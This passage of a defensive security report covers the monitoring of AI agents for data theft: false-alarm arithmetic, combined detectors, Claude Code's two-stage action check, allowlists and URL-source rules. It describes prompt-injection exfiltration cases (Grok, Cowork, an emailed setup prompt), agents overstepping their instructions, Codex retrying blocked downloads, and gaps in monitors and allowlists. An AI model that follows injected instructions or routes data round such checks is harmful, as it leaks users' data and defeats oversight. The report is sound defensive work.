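An action can also be influenced by outside content without being harmful. NeuroTaint would probably have flagged Grok's requests, since Grok would not have opened those addresses without the hostile page. But an agent that follows a useful link would not have opened that address without the page it came from either. In a further test, language models reviewed NeuroTaint's 203 alarms and decided which actions were unsafe. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, kept 179 of the 187 correct alarms and rejected all 16 false ones. NeuroTaint added about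 a quarter of a second per run, but the checks all ran after the action, so any stolen data would already have left.

### Legitimate agents that set off intrusion rules

Harmless behaviour is stranger on real computers than in most benchmarks. In July 2026, the security company Sophos published *When AI agents look like attackers*, based on seven days of data from June on coding agents running on customers' Windows machines under rules designed to stop intruders. Measured by the number of machines affected, rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2 per cent of the blocks, and rules against suspicious ways of running programs for 28.8 per cent.

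One cause was GStack, a popular set of add-on skills for coding agents. Its browsing skill connects the agent to a web browser by running a command that decrypts the browser's stored credentials. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, because the agent was only automating a browser session. It still thinks the rule was right to block the command, since intruders steal passwords the same way.

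In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download the Python installer from Python's official website using a built-in Windows program that intruders often use for downloads. Sophos blocked the attempt. After several more attempts, Codex switched to a second such program, which Sophos also blocked. Security analysts have long treated this kind of persistence as a sign of a human attacker.

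If a log records only the type of each action, the browsing skill looks much like the attack on Grok, because in both cases the agent decrypts something and then uses the web. The order rule could therefore raise an alarm about the skill, but the flow rule would not, because the encrypted data came from the user's own browser.

A company still can't safely exempt the skill by name. Someone who hijacked the agent could use the skill to decrypt the same credentials, and the trace would look normal until the agent sent the credentials out. The monitor needs to check where they are going, since a browser's login credential should go only to the site that issued it.

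Sophos calls its data "a first-pass, short signal dump". It doesn't report how many machines ran agents without triggering a rule, so no one can calculate a false-positive rate from the figures. But they show that harmless agents already perform some of the steps that security teams associate with theft.

### What order, content and provenance each add

None of these studies tests order alone. Zavrak's metadata classifiers come close, but their graphs link neighbouring calls in both directions and so don't record which came first. When Liu and colleagues removed the content rules from TraceAegis, its best F1 for the clinic fell only from 0.965 to 0.908. But that version must still have used some of the content, because it caught 91.7 per cent of all the abnormal traces, and half of those followed a familiar order.

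FIDES, as *Ghost in the Agent* describes it, is the closest thing to an order rule for open-ended agents. It raised alarms on two-thirds of the 140 scenarios in which a source and a risky call both occurred but the source did not influence the call. Order seems useful mainly when an agent has a fixed workflow to depart from.

Content made the largest difference in Zavrak's tests, but the best classifier, XGBoost, used it without regard to the order of the calls. It received the average and maximum of each embedding value across the session, which shuffling the calls would not change. The graph networks, which had information about neighbouring calls, did worse. The attacks in RAS-Eval changed the text of individual calls, so order may matter more in a theft like Grok's, where each step looks ordinary.

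Zavrak's graphs also linked calls when data passed between them, but these links added little. This was a weak test of provenance because the links depended on text from the start of a response reappearing in a later argument, and they ignored responses longer than 1,000 characters, which would exclude most web pages. Agent-Sentry and NeuroTaint tracked data more carefully and could separate sessions that contained the same calls.

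Both systems nevertheless did best with a language model to judge the unclear cases. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason, which is that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. Provenance can show that an account number came from a file, but not that the user wanted to pay whoever put it there. The paper reviews 26 benchmarks and data sets for agents and found none that tests the complete chain of provenance. None of the detector studies reports a test with encrypted instructions like those in the Grok attack, so a company worried about that attack would have to run its own test and include many of its ordinary sessions.

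## False alarms, and when to block instead of alert

A detector that does well in a test can still produce mostly false alarms in use, because a test usually contains many attacks and ordinary work contains very few. Before deciding how to respond to an alarm, a company needs to know how likely the alarm is to be real and how much harm a wrong response would do.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

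Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, depends on the detection rate d, the false-positive rate f and the share of sessions that attackers target, b. Of all sessions, a share d × b are attacks that raise an alarm, and a share f × (1 − b) are harmless sessions that also raise one. So:

precision = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The full system that Chauhan and Revankar tested caught 94 per cent of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless prompts. Suppose a company gets the same rates on a million sessions, and attackers target one session in 10,000.

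| Sessions | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 94 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 17,998 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 18,092 |

Only 94 of the 18,092 alarms are real, or about one in 190. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 3,000 hours, or 32 hours for every attack found.

The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

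| Share of sessions attacked | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 190 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

A better detection rate hardly helps. Even if the system caught every attack, only about one alarm in 180 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent, or one false alarm per 10,600 harmless sessions.

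The 1.8 per cent is uncertain because it comes from only 18 false alarms in 1,000 prompts. The share of alarms that are real could plausibly be anywhere between one in 120 and one in 300. Chauhan and Revankar also measured false alarms per prompt, and a session can contain many prompts. If a session had 20 prompts and each carried an independent 1.8 per cent risk, about 30 per cent of harmless sessions would raise an alarm. False alarms probably cluster in certain sessions, which would lower that figure, but a company should measure the rate per session before it hires analysts.

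### What a trial without false alarms can show

Chauhan and Revankar's canary detector raised no false alarms on the same 1,000 harmless prompts. If its true false-positive rate were f, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − f)^1000. Setting this to 5 per cent gives:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A detector that wrongly flags three prompts in every 1,000 therefore has a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. For large trials, dividing 3 by the number of harmless cases gives nearly the same limit on the false-alarm rate. A detector would have to process about 32,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to show, by trial alone, that it is good enough for half its alarms to be real.

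If the canary detector had a false-positive rate of 0.3 per cent and a detection rate of 30 per cent, only about one alarm in 100 would be real. The trial can't rule out a false-positive rate that high, but a random 128-bit canary practically never matches by accident, so a match almost certainly means that the planted string was sent out.

Even if a canary value is random, legitimate copies of it, such as backups, can cause false alarms if nobody has exempted them. A company needs to run a trial on its own outbound traffic to find these copies.

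### Joining detectors

A company with two detectors can raise an alarm when either one fires or only when both do. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the combined rates are:

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any fires | 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |
| All fire | d₁ × d₂ | f₁ × f₂ |

If the company alerts when any detector fires, it catches more attacks but gets at least as many false alarms as its noisiest detector raises alone. Alerting only when all detectors fire has the opposite effect. This can greatly improve precision if the detectors' errors are independent, because multiplying two small false-positive rates gives a much smaller one. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so the gain is often smaller than this calculation suggests.

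Chauhan and Revankar's results allow a rough check. Their full system fires when the activation probe or any other detector fires. The rates in the first three rows below therefore imply that the probe and at least one other detector both fired on about 65 per cent of attacks (88 + 71 − 94) and 0.5 per cent of harmless prompts (1.5 + 0.8 − 1.8).

| Rule | Attacks detected | False alarms | Real alarms, at one attack in 10,000 |
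|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 in 170 |
| System without the probe | 71% | 0.8% | 1 in 110 |
| Either fires | 94% | 1.8% | 1 in 190 |
| Both fire, estimated from the overlap | 65% | 0.5% | 1 in 80 |
| Both fire, if their mistakes were independent | 62% | 0.012% | 1 in 3 |

The last two rows differ because harmless prompts triggered both detectors at once about 40 times as often as they would if the detectors' errors were independent. The estimate is rough, since 0.5 per cent is only five prompts and Chauhan and Revankar tuned the full system separately. But it is a good reason to distrust any calculation that simply multiplies false-positive rates.

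The "any fires" rule works well when the added detector almost never raises a false alarm. In the same tests, adding the canary search to the filter on incoming text caught many more attacks without raising the false-positive rate. For noisy detectors, the "all fire" rule is usually better if the company can accept missing more attacks.

Anthropic uses an "all fire" arrangement in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check that a language model makes before the harness runs a risky action. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. The second reasons more carefully, but only about actions the first has flagged.

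| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Attacks missed, in 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Actions missed, in 52 real cases where Claude overstepped its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removed 95 per cent of the false alarms and kept 96 per cent of the correct blocks on the synthetic thefts. It did worse on the 52 real cases, where the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

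### When a noisy detector should block

Low precision is not always a reason to avoid automatic blocking. Let p be the precision, L the loss from a leak and C the cost of refusing a harmless request. Refusing does less harm on average than allowing when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

When one alarm in 190 is real, refusal is worthwhile if a leak does more than about 190 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A stolen database password easily meets this condition if a wrong refusal only makes the agent spend a few seconds finding another source, but it may not if the refusal delays a company's payroll.

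A noisy detector can be more useful as an automatic block that the agent can work around than as a source of alerts for people. An alert takes ten minutes of an analyst's time, and by then any stolen data has left.

Claude Code is built this way. When the check refuses an action, the harness sends Claude the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says that even a 0.4 per cent error rate would be a serious problem in long tasks if each error ended the session. In a session with 200 tool calls, the chance of at least one wrong refusal would be about 55 per cent if the errors were independent. Because a refusal doesn't end the session, most wrong refusals require only one retry.

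### The case for restricting destinations

Many security engineers would rather limit where an agent can send data than try to detect theft. Willison argues that "99% is a failing grade" in security, because an attacker will keep trying until they find the 1 per cent that gets through. He considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest of the three conditions in the lethal trifecta to remove.

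Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) adds that once hostile text has made an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, with no sign of the theft. This is too pessimistic for a log that records resolved arguments, which would have clearly shown Grok's theft, but no log can recover data that has already been sent.

A test at Anthropic in February 2026 is stronger evidence for restriction. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. It looked like routine setup work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them, encoded, to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from a trusted source, because the employee had entered the prompt, so none of the sequence rules for untrusted pages would have matched. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and destinations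 available to the agent would have stopped this.

The simplest such limit is an allowlist. Lan and colleagues gave their small agent a list of four permitted hosts and ran the attack 30 times. The agent tried to send the secret every time, the harness blocked every request, and no data got out.

By the earlier calculation, the true leak rate could be as high as about 10 per cent even with no leaks in 30 runs. This matters little here, because an allowlist follows a fixed rule and refuses any host that isn't on it. The choice of host is a more important limitation. Lan and colleagues picked one that no reasonable list would include, so the test shows that the refusal worked, but not that an allowlist stops a thief who uses a permitted site.

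They also tested a blocklist of suspicious features, such as certain domain endings and words like "collect" and "steal" in the address. It stopped every attempt too, but the sample attack in the study uses an address containing "collect". An attacker using an ordinary domain and no suspicious words in the address would not have triggered it.

### Rules for exact addresses

A list of trusted hosts works poorly for an assistant that browses the web. OpenAI notes that people visit many sites beyond a few well-known ones, and that people who see frequent warnings can learn to click through them without thinking. Many trusted sites also redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first host can miss the final destination.

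OpenAI's index of public pages is meant to deal with both problems, because it lists exact addresses rather than hosts. A match doesn't make the page trustworthy, and OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address. Embrace The Red calls the rule a significant improvement but warns that developers have to remember to apply it in every product. An earlier version, introduced in December 2023, was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps.

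Anthropic's web fetch tool checks addresses against the conversation instead of an index. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that came from the user, searches, the customer's own tools or earlier fetches. A request like Grok's would fail because Claude would have composed the address itself.

Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a newer Chinese edition of the documentation, adds that the tool refuses to fetch an address that seems to contain a key or password unless the same credential appears in the system prompt or the text of a user's message. The tool still refuses if the credential appears only in a tool's output, which should stop an agent from sending out a password it has just found in a file.

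According to the same page, if a company adds its own tool for running code, any address the code prints counts as having appeared in the conversation, even if Claude wrote the code and put private text in the address. The company has to close this gap itself, which it can do by excluding that tool's results with the url_sources setting. Anthropic also warns that some risk remains, and suggests turning off the fetch tool, limiting the number of fetches or adding an allowlist when leaks are a concern.

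### Permitted routes that still leak

The leak Ayush Paul found in Claude did not break Anthropic's rule, because every address Claude opened had appeared on an earlier page. Willison (2026) adds that the hostile page was visible only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the link in a browser would not have seen it.

Anthropic's fix, which stopped the tool from opening links found in fetched pages, may not cover every product. The newer developer documentation still lists earlier fetches as a permitted source of addresses by default. A company building its own agent on Claude can use url_sources to accept addresses from searches but not from fetched pages.

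Allowlists have a similar problem, as Anthropic discovered with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Cowork may contact only listed hosts, and the list has to include Anthropic's own servers because the product can't run without them. Outside researchers reported an attack in which a file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved host.

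Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that permits everything the listed host can do. To fix the flaw, it put a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine, the isolated computer where the agent's code runs. The proxy reads requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those that carry the session's own token, so an attacker's key no longer works. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's.

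Other companies have made simpler mistakes with their lists. Willison notes that the default list for the browser in Google's Antigravity included a public service that lets anyone log incoming requests. Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers who registered it received customer data from Salesforce's agent. Salesforce corrected the list and added a separate check on the links its agent may produce.

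Small differences in how software matches hosts also matter. Lan and colleagues' list matched exact names, while an entry in Anthropic's fetch tool automatically includes subdomains, so example.com covers docs.example.com. This saves work, but it would allow requests to an old subdomain that an attacker had taken over. Anthropic also warns that a name containing a letter from another alphabet can look identical to the real one.

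Strict isolation can also make monitoring harder. Security software on a laptop can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine, and companies have complained to Anthropic about this. The companies' administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

These failures are a reason not to rely on destination rules alone, but the rules are still worth using. Most of the attacks described here depended on a new host or a newly composed address, which a rule can block without any analysis of the data being sent. The remaining thefts have to use a permitted route, where a canary or a comparison with the conversation can still reveal them.

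### Holding the request

A monitor can prevent a leak if it holds each outbound request until it has finished checking it. Simple checks are fast enough to run on every request. Chauhan and Revankar's canary search added about 2 milliseconds, and their full system added about 16. Checking with a language model takes longer, so Claude Code skips the check for actions such as reading files and editing files inside the project, and uses the slower second stage only on flagged actions.

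The model that checks Claude Code's actions reads the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or tool results. Hostile text in a web page therefore can't influence it directly, and Claude's explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. But it also can't determine whether a value came from a tool's output or Claude made it up.

A check like this can also consider more than the destination host. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent was about to post a script on GitHub's public snippet service to share it for debugging. Many companies would have GitHub on their allowlist, but auto mode should block the post because the user may consider the script confidential.

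Retries are riskier when the agent has been hijacked. Claude Code hands control to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the process if nobody is available. If each attempt at theft had an independent 5.7 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 16 per cent before three refusals and 69 per cent before 20. The real risk is probably lower, because repeated attempts would often get the same answer. Even so, a strong signal such as a canary should end the session at the first refusal.

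### What people notice when asked

Asking the user may be no safer than leaving the decision to software, because people approve almost everything. In Anthropic's records, Claude Code users accepted about 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people were careless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a more direct test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so adding their review to the automatic check would have raised detection by less than one percentage point.

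The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its feature works. But the gap is so large that a company should not rely on routine approval requests to stop a theft.

Asking people for approval less often should help. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox with no network access by default, permission requests fell by 84 per cent. Restricting destinations therefore works well alongside asking for approval, because people can focus on the few requests to new destinations.

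The question must also give the user enough information to answer it. Showing the full address, as ChatGPT's warning does, would have been enough in Grok's case, but not if Grok had encrypted the user's questions first. Lan and colleagues add that a hostile request can be framed as a connectivity check, which most users can't judge.

Watching the agent and interrupting it can't replace blocking. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting can save a coding task that is drifting off course, but a single web request takes well under a second, so the data would be gone before anyone could step in.

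### Choosing a response

The right response depends on how often a signal appears in harmless work, whether a person can judge it, and what a wrong refusal costs. For the signals covered so far, a reasonable starting point would be:

| What the monitor finds | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A canary going to a destination with no exemption | Refuse and end the session | Accidental matches practically never happen |
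| A real credential going to a host other than the service that issued it | Refuse | An exact match is reliable, and legitimate exceptions are rare |
| A host outside the list of an agent with a fixed job | Refuse, and let an administrator add the host if necessary | The agent needs few destinations, so a complete list is practical |
| A long unreadable value going to a new host | Refuse, and let the agent try another way | A person can't judge the value, and a retry is cheap |
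| Readable text from the conversation in a newly composed address | Ask the user, showing the text and the host | The user may want to share it |
| A new host whose name came from decrypted or untrusted content | Ask the user to approve that exact host | Legitimate files and ordinary links can produce the same pattern |
| A match on the order rule alone, high entropy alone, or an encrypted block next to its key | Record it for review and check later requests more strictly | Harmless sessions produce these signals too often |

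If nobody is available to approve a request that needs approval, the harness should refuse it. The harness should also refuse any request that matches a canary, whatever the other signals are, as grith does. If a product averages its signals, a familiar host could cancel out a canary match, which would be a mistake given the Cowork case.

Weak signals become more useful once a strong one has revealed an attack. If an analyst traces a canary match to a web page, other sessions that read the page are much more likely to be under attack than the usual one in 10,000. If one in 100 of them is under attack, then with a 94 per cent detection rate and a 1.8 per cent false alarm rate, about one alarm in three is real, and an analyst can reasonably investigate every alarm from those sessions.
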